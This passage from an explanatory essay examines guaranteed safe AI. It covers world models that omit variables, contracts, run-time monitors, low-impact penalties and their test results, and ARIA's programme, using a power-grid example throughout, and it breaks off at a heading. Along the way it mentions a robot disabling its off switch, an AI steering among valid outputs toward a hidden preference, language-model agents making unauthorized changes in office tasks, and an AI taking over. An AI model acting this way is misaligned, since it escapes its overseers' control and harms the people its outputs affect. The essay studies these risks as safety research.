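With the middle range, the verifier rejects the original schedule of 1,500 MW but accepts one of 1,420 MW, which keeps the flow between 860 and 980 MW. With the widest range, production would have to be at most 1,400 MW to protect the line and at least 1,450 MW to supply the neighbors, so no schedule can do both. In general, no schedule works if the range is wider than 150 MW, the gap between what the neighbors need and what the line can carry.

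A model that allows anything to happen is sound but useless, because no plan is safe in it. A guarantee can also be useless because its assumptions are too narrow. For example, it is easy to prove that the line is safe if demand is exactly 540 MW, but demand will hardly ever be exactly that.

Engineers can sometimes avoid this trade-off by letting the range depend on the plan. Suppose they know that customers never switch off more than 2 MW for each extra dollar, and that demand may exceed the forecast by up to 20 MW. A schedule that raises the price by $50 then has to work for demand from 440 to 560 MW. One that raises it by $10 only has to work for demand from 520 to 560 MW, so the verifier can approve any production from 1,410 to 1,520 MW. Plans that disturb customers less are therefore easier to approve, but only because someone has supplied the figure of 2 MW per dollar.

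Nobody can prove the lower limit on demand from the model. A mathematical proof of the inclusion requires f in mathematical form, and nobody can write down the real dynamics of a town. In practice, the evidence for the limit comes from equipment ratings, past records or experiments. Widening the range also does not address harm outside the model, because the model still has no variable for a cold house.

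### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The right-hand column below adds what each level implies for someone looking for an omitted variable.

| Level | World model | Finding an omitted variable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the AI's training data | There is no model to inspect |
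| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings are opaque | Tests may expose it, but inspection can't |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested on whether they give enough weight to models that people have made | Easier if a human-made model already includes it |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | An auditor can notice a missing arrow |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The proof covers the dynamics but not the starting conditions |
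| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing can be missing, but few useful statements are this general |

The exception at level 4 is serious because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physics alone, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. A single system can also combine levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers might model sensors at level 5, but they don't expect that rigor for social phenomena.

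Learned models often get their boundary from the task they were trained on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, distinguish having enough information for a task from having enough for safety. Two situations may have the same expected reward but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. They cite MuZero as a model that learns only what it needs for planning, such as rewards and the value of positions, without reconstructing its observations. A similar model trained to predict the cost of power might treat two evenings as identical even if a hospital is running on its last generator on one of them.

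### People as a set of possible behaviors

The framework models people using *nondeterminism*, which means the proof must hold for every behavior in a set, without assigning probabilities to those behaviors. Dalrymple and colleagues chose this because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and easy to interpret. They note that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence.

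This works well for the inattentive staff in the control room. The model can let them correct an overload at the next interval, an hour later or never. If the proof holds even when they never look at a screen, because automatic equipment cuts production in time, then complacency can't invalidate it, and the engineers don't need to know how complacent people become. They do need to include the harmful actions staff could take, such as switching off that equipment, but there are a limited number of those in a control room.

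The method doesn't work for modeling a person who reads a chatbot's message. If the model allows readers to do anything, a reader could hurt somebody after reading "good morning", so the verifier must reject that message. It must also reject sending no message, since people can hurt each other without reading anything. To get a useful result, the modeler has to exclude some reactions, and each exclusion is a claim about human psychology.

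### Whether such models are possible

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the framework, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can yet describe physical and biological systems completely enough to prove anything strong about them. His example is NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers used a verification tool to show that certain internal bugs wouldn't make the landing software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software, so flawless code would leave most of the risk.

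Biology looks even harder to simulate. Dickson points out that in 2022, researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Measuring the starting conditions would also be hard. A map of about a millionth of one human brain took years to make and filled 1.4 petabytes.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact, like a demand forecast given as a range. In her example, scientists could show that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell, without simulating a body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because overapproximation usually rules out some safe cases along with the unsafe ones.

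Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the framework, finds it laughable to claim that sound models can be feasible without being vacuous. He wants to see a working demonstration instead of more papers. Another researcher, who broadly agreed with him, asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Ammann had presented the framework as a way to contain AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology.

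Ammann's reply refutes Dickson's argument from detailed simulation. Engineers don't need the position of every atom to prove that demand can't fall by more than the load connected to the line. But the virus example also shows how a boundary can exclude a danger. Dickson had mentioned that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which a check on whether viruses can enter cells wouldn't detect.

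The critics are largely right about psychology. Ammann herself doubts that the framework suits chatbots, or problems that depend on individual actions that don't average out. Averaging is also less reliable when an AI's output reaches everyone at once. Suppose 1,000 customers use 0.1 MW each and have a 10 percent chance of switching off. If they decide independently, demand will almost always fall by 7 to 13 MW. If they all follow the same published forecast, it will fall by 100 MW one day in ten and otherwise not at all. The average drop is 10 MW in both cases, but it is safe to model customers by that average only when they decide independently.

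Dalrymple and colleagues offer two broader defenses. They point out that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them visible. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them true. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. But a dangerous plan needs only one predictable path to harm, so this doesn't show that we can model every path, as a proof of safety requires.

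Asking for a demonstration is still fair. AI agents can now write large proofs, as the work on encryption software showed, but a larger proof doesn't establish that its world model allows for everything that can happen.

### Contracts and design domains

Engineers can handle a boundary they can't prove by using an *assume-guarantee contract*, which states what one part of a system guarantees and what it relies on. With production of 1,440 MW, the district's contract can guarantee a flow of at most 1,000 MW as long as local demand stays above 440 MW. Somebody else then has to guarantee the 440 MW. The grid company could, for example, pay miners to agree never to switch off more than a fixed amount at once. Dalrymple and colleagues describe techniques that automatically infer such contracts for systems whose AI components have no formal specification.

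Contracts can fail when they rely on each other in a circle. Suppose the proof about the line assumes a low price, and the proof about the price assumes that flow on the line is below its limit. Both proofs may be correct while the price and the flow rise together. This circularity is harmless if each guarantee for one hour relies only on guarantees for earlier hours, because engineers can then check the hours in order from a known starting state.

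An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions that engineers design a system for, such as certain roads and weather for a self-driving car. In Dalrymple and colleagues' driving example, the car meets its full specification inside the domain and a smaller set of core safety rules outside it. Such domains usually list conditions that the system can't affect. But the system's output may change a variable that the world model omits and so push the world out of the domain, as when other drivers become more aggressive around cautious automated cars.

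One remedy is to write the specification so that it requires the system to stay inside the model's domain. The paper proposes this for physics, where a plan would also have to keep the system within the conditions for which the theory is known to be accurate. Grid engineers who have data only for price rises of up to $50 could likewise require that every schedule raise prices by no more than $50. The verifier would then check one of the model's assumptions, at least for prices that the model can calculate.

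### Hazard analysis of the wider system

Contracts and design domains help with assumptions that somebody has already written down. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that grew out of the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, is a way to find more of them. It starts from the losses that people want to prevent:

1. The analysts list unacceptable losses, such as damaged equipment or people without heating.
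2. They draw everyone and everything that controls part of the system, including managers, regulators and markets, together with the information each receives.
3. For every control action, they ask how it could cause a loss if somebody omitted it, took it at the wrong time, or continued it for too long, or if taking it at all would be dangerous.
4. They work out what could lead to each of these cases.

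For the power schedule, the analysts might notice that the AI gets no signal when a high price coincides with a cold night. They could notice this without an equation for household heating, because heating was on the list of losses from the start. STPA can't guarantee a complete list, though, because the list depends on who takes part. A group made up only of grid engineers may not think of tenants.

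### Run-time monitors

The framework also uses *run-time monitors*, which hand control to a simpler backup when measurements contradict the model. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection applies only to an unconditional guarantee, since a conditional one requires someone to check whether its condition still holds.

The backup must also have time to act. Suppose customers in the district can switch off 100 MW over five minutes, and the plants can cut production by 10 MW per minute. At 1,480 MW of production and 540 MW of demand, the line carries 940 MW. If the plants start cutting one minute after demand begins to fall, they remove 40 MW in the remaining four minutes, and the flow peaks at exactly 1,000 MW. If they start after two minutes, it peaks at 1,010 MW. At the original 1,500 MW of production, even an immediate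 response is too slow. And if miners switch off almost instantly, as some in Texas do, a monitor can't prevent the overload, so the schedule needs a larger margin.

Engineers can build this calculation into the proof. In one design that Ammann describes, an advanced controller runs the system while the verifier checks, only a couple of steps ahead, that the system will stay in a state from which the simple backup can recover. If the check fails, the backup takes over at the next step. This is much easier than proving the advanced controller safe for all time. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period and shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode if it doesn't pass verification again. Short periods limit how far errors can build up, but engineers have to take new measurements to check their assumptions at each renewal. Otherwise, every daily proof can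 succeed even as staff become less attentive over many months.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) applies a similar idea to learned models. In one example, a warehouse robot trained mostly in the main corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there. Current estimates of a model's error often assume that the robot will keep visiting the same places. Delgrange proposes updating these estimates during operation, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data about it. The proposal is a research agenda, and a robot built this way would still need some sign that forklifts matter.

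Meters on the lines can't detect a cold house, and thermometers in people's homes wouldn't be enough to raise an alarm, because a monitor also needs a prediction to compare each measurement with. The model predicts nothing about homes, so no reading there could contradict it. The health algorithm that overlooked sick patients would also have passed a check of its predictions against measurements, because it predicted costs accurately.

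### When a variable can stay outside the model

For safety, it makes sense to reverse the law of inertia that planning models use and assume that the output affects every variable on the analysts' list until someone gives a good reason to leave a variable out. There are three good reasons: the output has no path to the variable, someone has proved a limit on its effect through that path, or a monitor will detect trouble while a safe fallback is still available. A limit can come from physical ratings, a worst-case assumption or a cap on the gain of a feedback loop.

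| Variable in the grid example | Reason to leave it out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How the weather responds to the schedule | No path | Tomorrow's temperature doesn't depend on which plants run, though the model still needs a range for it |
| Why miners switch off | A limit | Equipment ratings show how much load can disappear |
| How closely staff watch the screens | A limit | The proof holds even if nobody is watching |
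| Slow changes in customers' habits | A monitor with a fallback | Meters show the drift, and a smaller schedule is ready in time |
| Whether households can afford heating | None | |

Household heating fails on all three counts. The schedule affects it through the price, the harm has no obvious limit, and no meter on the grid detects it. Unless the engineers add a price ceiling to the specification, they should tell whoever approves the schedule that the proof doesn't cover heating.

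## Adding low-impact constraints to a specification

Every reason for leaving a variable out of a model applies only to variables that somebody has already listed. A *low-impact constraint* is meant to cover the rest by limiting how far an action may change the world at all. Researchers developed such constraints mainly for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the objective of such a system as

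U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact, and μ is the weight on impact. They put a ceiling on u, because otherwise a large enough success could pay for any amount of impact.

To define R, a designer needs a *baseline*, the course of events to compare the actual one against, and a *deviation measure*, a number for how far apart the two are. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separates these choices and tests combinations of them in tiny simulated worlds where a robot moves between squares.

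### Two measures of deviation

In one of these worlds, a box blocks the robot's way to its goal. On the shortest route, the robot pushes the box down into a corner and can't move it out again. If the robot takes a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right, where it can still be moved afterwards.

An obvious measure is whether the robot can get back to the baseline state. It fails here because the robot can't exactly undo either push. The robot can push the box back from the right, but then it ends up on the other side of the box. Both routes get the maximum penalty, so the robot takes the shorter one.

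*Relative reachability* instead measures how many states an action puts out of reach:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0).

The sum runs over all N states x. Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, and in the simplest version R(s, x) is 1 if the robot can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. Suppose there are 20 states and the robot could reach all of them from the baseline. If it can reach 18 after pushing the box right and 8 after pushing it into the corner, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.6.

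*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the penalty measures how much an action changes the robot's ability to achieve them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score the robot could still get on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose the robot could score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 on three auxiliary goals if it did nothing. After pushing the box right, it could score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, so the penalty is 0.2/2 = 0.1. After pushing the box into the corner, it could score 0, 0.6 and 1, so the penalty is 1.2/2 = 0.6.

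Random goals can work because very different goals often depend on the same things. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean factory floor. In the box world, five random goals were enough.

This penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. A robot that disables its off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty that counted only losses would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty also discourages changes for the better.

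### What to compare the world with

In another simulated world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the *starting state*, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change. With either measure, the robot took the dish off the belt to prevent this, although the dish wasn't in its way. Researchers call this *interference*. A power planner with the same baseline would treat the evening rise in demand as damage, and could lower its penalty by keeping people from cooking dinner.

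The *inaction* baseline is what would have happened if the robot had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can cause *offsetting*. In a third world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the robot earns 50 points for taking it off. Since the vase breaks in the baseline, an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The robot therefore took the vase off, collected the points and put the vase back on the belt.

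The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. The robot is penalized for the rescue once. After that, the vase is safe whether or not the robot acts, so putting it back would be a new deviation.

This comparison needs a correction for delayed effects. If a robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the damage is part of the baseline. The correction is to simulate the future twice, once after the action and once after doing nothing, with the robot idle from then on in both. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the penalty for the action includes the breakage.

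With stepwise inaction, both measures led to nearly ideal behavior in all three worlds. Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five worlds. Their full method produced good behavior in all five, while relative reachability with its original inaction baseline failed in two. They expect relative reachability would pass if it used their baseline and also counted gains, so the choice of measure may matter less than the other design choices.

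### Results in a larger simulated world

SafeLife is a test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. An agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, but its points don't depend on whether it destroys fragile green patterns along the way. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with what they would have become without the agent.

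Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents with a single auxiliary goal that nobody designed by hand. A neural network learned to compress the game screen into one number, and the goal was to make that number large. The table compares these agents with ones that the same algorithm trained without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
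|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder penalty on every changed cell prevented more damage in two of the static tasks but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, agents with that penalty usually earned nothing. At five times the standard weight on attainable utility, the agents became more cautious, and at higher weights they stopped moving altogether. The agents faced the same levels in testing as in training, so the results don't show how well their caution carries over to new levels.

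SafeLife leaves the green cells out of the agent's reward, but the agent can still see them. The test therefore shows that a low-impact penalty can make up for an incomplete objective, but not what happens when the world model is incomplete. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary scores don't reflect.

### Plans that leave other agents' options open

Attainable utility preservation protects the AI's own abilities, which can differ from other people's. A tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can still use the tool, but a shorter person can't. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, use this example to argue that a planner should consider what everyone else will be able to do afterwards. They define three kinds of plan, each of which reaches the planner's own goal:

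- A *fluent-preserving* plan changes as few facts as possible beyond those in the goal.
- A *policy-preserving* plan blocks as few as possible of the plans that other agents may want to carry out.
- A *goal-preserving* plan blocks as few as possible of their goals, even if they have to reach them another way.

The method turns each definition into an ordinary planning problem with costs. To find a goal-preserving plan, the software first reaches its own goal and saves a copy of the resulting state. From that copy, it tries to achieve each of the other agents' goals in turn, adding a cost for every goal it has to give up. The lowest-cost solution begins with the goal-preserving plan.

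The experiments covered the oil-leaking truck described earlier and nine problems adapted from standard planning tests. Added up over these ten problems, the published results are:

| Kind of plan | Other agents' plans blocked (of 52) | Other agents' goals blocked (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 6 |
| Fluent-preserving | 33 | 4 |
| Policy-preserving | 11 | Not reported |
| Goal-preserving | Not reported | 1 |

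Changing fewer facts helped only a little. With the fluent-preserving plan, the truck changed 13 facts instead of 17 but still blocked all three of the animals' goals. In a floor-painting problem, the fluent-preserving plan blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. Goal-preserving planning protected goals better but took between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, compared with at most half a second for ordinary planning.

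Someone also has to list the other agents and what they may want. If a power planner's list contains "keep the house at 18 degrees for under $200 a month", the planner can try to preserve that goal, provided its vocabulary includes bills and temperatures.

### Learning from feedback after deployment

People affected by a system can report harms that its designers never listed. In 2022, Sandhya Saisubramanian, Ece Kamar and Shlomo Zilberstein described a method in which people mark or correct a deployed system's actions that have bad side effects. The system learns to predict a penalty for similar actions, then makes a new plan. The original task keeps priority, but the designer sets a *slack*, the amount of performance the system may give up to avoid side effects. If the cheapest power schedule costs $1 million and the slack is 2 percent, the planner may spend up to $20,000 more on a schedule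 that should cause fewer complaints.

Feedback can therefore add what the original model lacked, but only after somebody suffers the harm, notices it and traces it to the system. A family with an unaffordable heating bill may not know that an AI wrote the schedule. To learn when to expect harm, the system also needs information that distinguishes the harmful cases, such as the outdoor temperature.

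### Low impact as a formal requirement

A verifier can check a limit on impact like any other requirement. Ammann gives as an example of a specification an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. One way to write it is

P(harm | plan) − P(harm | do nothing) ≤ δ.

A relative bound is useful when some of the risk is unavoidable. If a storm has a 3 percent chance of causing an outage whatever the schedule, a verifier with an absolute limit of 1 percent will reject every schedule. A verifier with a relative bound, with δ set to 0.1 percentage points, will accept any schedule that keeps the risk at or below 3.1 percent.

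How strict the bound is depends on its baseline. A grid with no schedule would probably fail, and if doing nothing has a 90 percent chance of leaving a hospital without power, a schedule with a 50 percent chance easily satisfies the bound. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem for a car on a winding road. At every moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash that spills the coffee anyway, so the robot driver isn't penalized for spilling it. A better baseline would be following the road or, for a grid, using the schedule that human operators would have written. But someone has to choose such a baseline separately for each task.

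Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, puts low impact fourth among five ranked objectives for an AI that people can switch off. It comes after waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, and before being useful. The low-impact term is a version of attainable utility preservation for an AI that is unsure what state the world is in:

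impact = (1/k) × Σ |E[uᵢ] before the action − E[uᵢ] after it|,

where u₁ to u_k are auxiliary goals and E is the average over the states the AI considers possible. Each objective has a weight, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that no gain in usefulness can pay for giving up a higher-ranked objective. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-round game then meets all four safety objectives. If the learned objectives and the planning are slightly wrong, the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the error.

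The ranking solves the problem that a large enough reward could outweigh any amount of impact. However, the one-round formula assumes that doing nothing leaves the world as it is, so the evening rise in demand on a power grid would count as impact. The average also covers only states the AI can represent.

### Tests on language-model agents

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that most recent work on language-model agents measures side effects instead of preventing them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorized, and any other change the agent made counted as collateral damage. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email might also comment on a linked internal ticket.

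Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. For clear requests, the figure among successful runs was 4.1 percent. Models with similar success rates differed widely, from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. These figures don't measure how much harm the changes did.

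A low-impact constraint covers only changes that its test records. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) points out that such tests treat reading as harmless, or at worst as wasted effort, and studies cases where merely reading something removes an option the agent needs later.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a penalty directly. Several weaker models score each action the agent could take, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a cautious default. The weight on the penalty adjusts itself after every step:

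new weight = old weight + η × (loss − α),

where the loss is 1 if a violation occurred and 0 if not, α is the acceptable violation rate and η is the step size. With α at 10 percent and η at 0.1, a violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore holds steady when one step in ten is a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate can't exceed α, even if the situations change in a hostile way, as long as the cautious default is always safe and the penalty is never zero for any other action.

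They tested this on text adventure games with labels for unethical actions. These are the results for one game:

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

A moderate penalty didn't reduce the reward in this game, but a strict one reduced it substantially. The method also worked in a software test where researchers had told the agent to misbehave. Its guarantee depends on someone observing each violation, so it can't limit a harm that nobody records. Overman and Bayati add that the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls an average over many steps.

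### Harm the penalty can't register

Relative reachability, attainable utility and the bound relative to doing nothing are all calculated from states of the world model. If two plans lead to the same modeled states, they get the same penalty, even if they affect omitted variables differently. Simulating the future with and without the plan doesn't reveal these effects, since the omitted variables are missing from both simulations.

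A low-impact constraint can still limit hidden harm indirectly, if that harm tends to accompany visible change. Suppose hidden harm h is never more than c times the visible deviation d. If the verifier proves that d is at most D, then

h ≤ c × D.

A power grid model, for example, may have no variable for air pollution, but a plant's smoke is roughly proportional to its output. A schedule that keeps every plant within 5 percent of its usual output therefore can't increase pollution by much more than 5 percent, even if none of the engineers thought about smoke.

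A limit on changes in output works poorly for prices. In the earlier pricing example, plants A and B normally meet all the demand. If a schedule holds B just 1 MW below its usual output, the expensive plant C has to supply the missing megawatt. B and C have each changed their output by 1 MW, but C now sets the price for everyone, and buyers pay an extra $41,250 for the hour. The limit would have to be almost zero to prevent this.

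The problem is worse for short messages. In the earlier example about gas stations, announcing a 70 percent chance of a shortage instead of 10 percent changes only one number on a screen, but it leads drivers to empty the pumps. In a model that contains the message but not the drivers, both announcements would be equally small changes. No value of c is useful here, because a message's effect depends on what it means to its readers, not on how much of the modeled world it alters.

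A penalty can make hidden harm more likely. Suppose a planner can relieve a congested power line either by changing the output of several plants or by asking households to turn down their heating. If the penalty counts only changes at the plants, it will favor the second option, which leaves homes colder.

Armstrong and Levinstein try to make visible change a better guide by measuring an enormous number of unrelated things. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and closing figures from the Shanghai stock exchange. With V standing for all these measurements together, the penalty is the largest difference between

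P(V = v | AI on) and P(V = v | AI off)

for any possible set of values v. Nobody needs to care about these measurements for their own sake. With millions or billions of them, an AI that began to take over the world would almost certainly disturb some. This is a plausible defense against catastrophes, which leave traces everywhere, if the AI can estimate the probabilities. It would do little for one cold household, whose troubles would disappear in the noise.

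### Distant effects, inaction and useful work

Critics object that everything has an impact, since even moving a few atoms eventually changes the weather, so a strict limit would forbid every action. Armstrong and Levinstein reply that only effects somebody could predict in advance should count. In their example, an AI serves apricots instead of biscuits to a fickle voter, who then decides a close election. Judged before breakfast, serving apricots made neither candidate noticeably more likely to win, so the impact was low. This reply works well for chaotic processes like the weather. But it also means that an effect the AI can't predict because its model lacks a variable will count as low impact, even if a better model would have predicted it.

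Small effects can also add up. If 1,000 separate planners each raise the price of power by 5 cents, the price rises by $50, even though each planner has stayed within a strict limit. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but they say this only patches one problem and doesn't prove that no others remain.

Another objection is that useful work has a high impact. A penalty strong enough to prevent disasters might also prevent a cure for cancer, which would change the world enormously. Designers could start with a very high weight on impact and lower it until the AI does something useful. Turner and colleagues found this approach encouraging in their small worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that lowering the weight might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, with no safe setting in between.

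They prefer to exempt the one effect people want. The AI may send a message, and the penalty compares worlds with and without the AI in which the same message went out. This discourages the AI from influencing the world in any other way. But they state that this approach "does not make the message O itself safe", where O is the output. For a verified plan or forecast, the exemption therefore leaves the most important path of influence, the output itself, unconstrained.

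Another of their proposals splits the job of aiming a laser to deflect an asteroid between two AIs. One calculates the horizontal aim and the other the vertical aim, each assuming the other is switched off. Each expects the laser to miss, so each can give the right number and still count as low impact. In a comment on Armstrong's (2017) post *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy replies that people with a formal model of the laser and the asteroid could ask a safe mathematical oracle for the answer instead. If the AI has to work out the physics, asking it for the "correct" coordinate could let it exploit some unintended influence on the world.

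Researchers still have no agreed definition of low impact. Naiff and Goel (2023) call a formal definition "elusive" in *Low-impact agency*. The Alignment Forum's page *low impact* says that critics rejected most of Armstrong's early suggestions, but describes even that as progress.

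## Whether unmodeled influence is negligible in narrow technical domains

None of the remedies so far removes the influence of the output itself. But that influence might be too small to matter if people ask AI only for narrow technical results, such as a proof, a molecule or a schedule for a power grid.

The case for ignoring unmodeled influence in narrow technical domains is good. Where the science is well understood, engineers know which quantities affect which and are unlikely to overlook an important one. If few people make choices between the output and its effect, there are few reactions to predict. A short output leaves an AI little room to manipulate anyone, and an output that is easy to check won't reach users with an error. Influence along a causal path is also the product of the strengths of its links, and in a narrow domain most paths to the wider world should have a link close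 to zero, as with the controller of a valve in a sealed tank, which has no obvious way to change public opinion.

Ammann makes much the same distinction for guaranteed safe AI. She considers the approach best suited to domains that have a solid scientific basis and aren't dominated by chaotic dynamics, and she names electrical grids, supply chains and research processes as good candidates. For the same reasons, she doubts that it suits chatbots or problems that depend on individual people. Natural language, for example, is too open for a formal definition of safety.

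Her criteria concern whether people can build a good model of a domain, not how much an output affects things outside that domain.

### Where ARIA's programme stood in May 2026

ARIA's programme has narrowed its aims. It originally set out to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement less likely, and the programme had turned to making society more resilient instead. It had also moved £18 million from training specialized models to building tools, because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected. The money for tools was fully committed, but some of the money for applications was not. The programme was due to end in late 2027.

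The first applications are in cybersecurity, partly because AI is making attacks easier. HACMS, a US military research programme, had already shown that formally verified components could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter. Proofs about larger systems used to take too much human labor, but AI can now do much of that work. Dalrymple, then director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, adds in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that feedback comes much faster in information technology. His leading idea was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once had dedicated wires now run over the internet.

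Energy, transport and medical devices are still on the list for later. These are reasons to expect quick and useful results, and verified software has a good record within the limits of its proofs. But neither document argues that the side effects will be small.

### Steerable and inherent influence

An AI has *steerable* influence when it can choose among valid answers. For example, if a thousand schedules meet the specification, an AI with a hidden preference can pick the one that suits it. An answer also has *inherent* influence, which consists of the effects it would have regardless of what produced it.

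Let h(v) be the harm that follows if people use a valid output v, h₀ the harm if they get no output, and m the smallest h(v) among all the outputs that the verifier would accept. Then

h(v) − h₀ = (m − h₀) + (h(v) − m).

The first bracket is inherent, because every valid output adds at least that much, and the second is steerable, because it depends on which valid output the AI chooses. Suppose three schedules pass, and they add $10,000, $12,000 and $30,000 to a town's heating bills. The inherent part is $10,000, and an AI could deliberately add up to $20,000 more by choosing the worst schedule. If the specification allowed only the first schedule, the AI could add nothing more, but households would still pay the $10,000.

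Narrow tasks and strict specifications shrink the steerable part of the influence, and proving that an answer is unique, as Ammann proposes, nearly eliminates it. The inherent part depends on what people can do with the answer, which varies widely even between two branches of mathematics.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, the theorem it proves matches the formal statement, and the proof is valid.

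Few domains are narrower than this one. The "world model" is a set of logical rules and three standard axioms. It describes which statements follow from others, and has no variable for mathematicians, their computers or anything they might do with the theorem.

The steerable part is still large, because one theorem can have a vast number of proofs. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a version released five days after the original has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Millions of lines of code could also hide a malicious program that runs when somebody compiles them, and dozens of people compiled them. To rule out interference with the result, the final checks used an inert export of the proof, which malicious code in the source files couldn't reach.

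Keeping the theorem and deleting the proof would remove nearly all of this influence, but mathematicians want the new ideas in the proof. Rubinstein has been writing a readable guide with help from three AI systems. The 265-page draft from November 22 still reduced the result to thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. What Claude happened to choose will probably influence what number theorists study for years, though it is hard to see much harm in that.

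The theorem's inherent influence is small because most mathematicians already believed it. An algorithm that depends on the hypothesis runs just as well before anyone proves it. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller published a test for prime numbers that is always right if a generalized form of the hypothesis holds. A later version only has to try every base up to 2(ln n)², which is about a million bases for a 1,024-bit number n. Alpöge's release also proves the generalized form it requires, so the guarantee is now unconditional. But computers already had other reliable ways to find primes, so nobody gained a new ability.

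The unmodeled influence of a surprising theorem can be more than negligible. Computer scientists widely believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size, but OpenAI refuted it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, mentions that the refutation has already led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind some newer encryption methods. A verifier checking the proof would have found nothing in it to indicate this use.

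### Factoring a number that protects nothing

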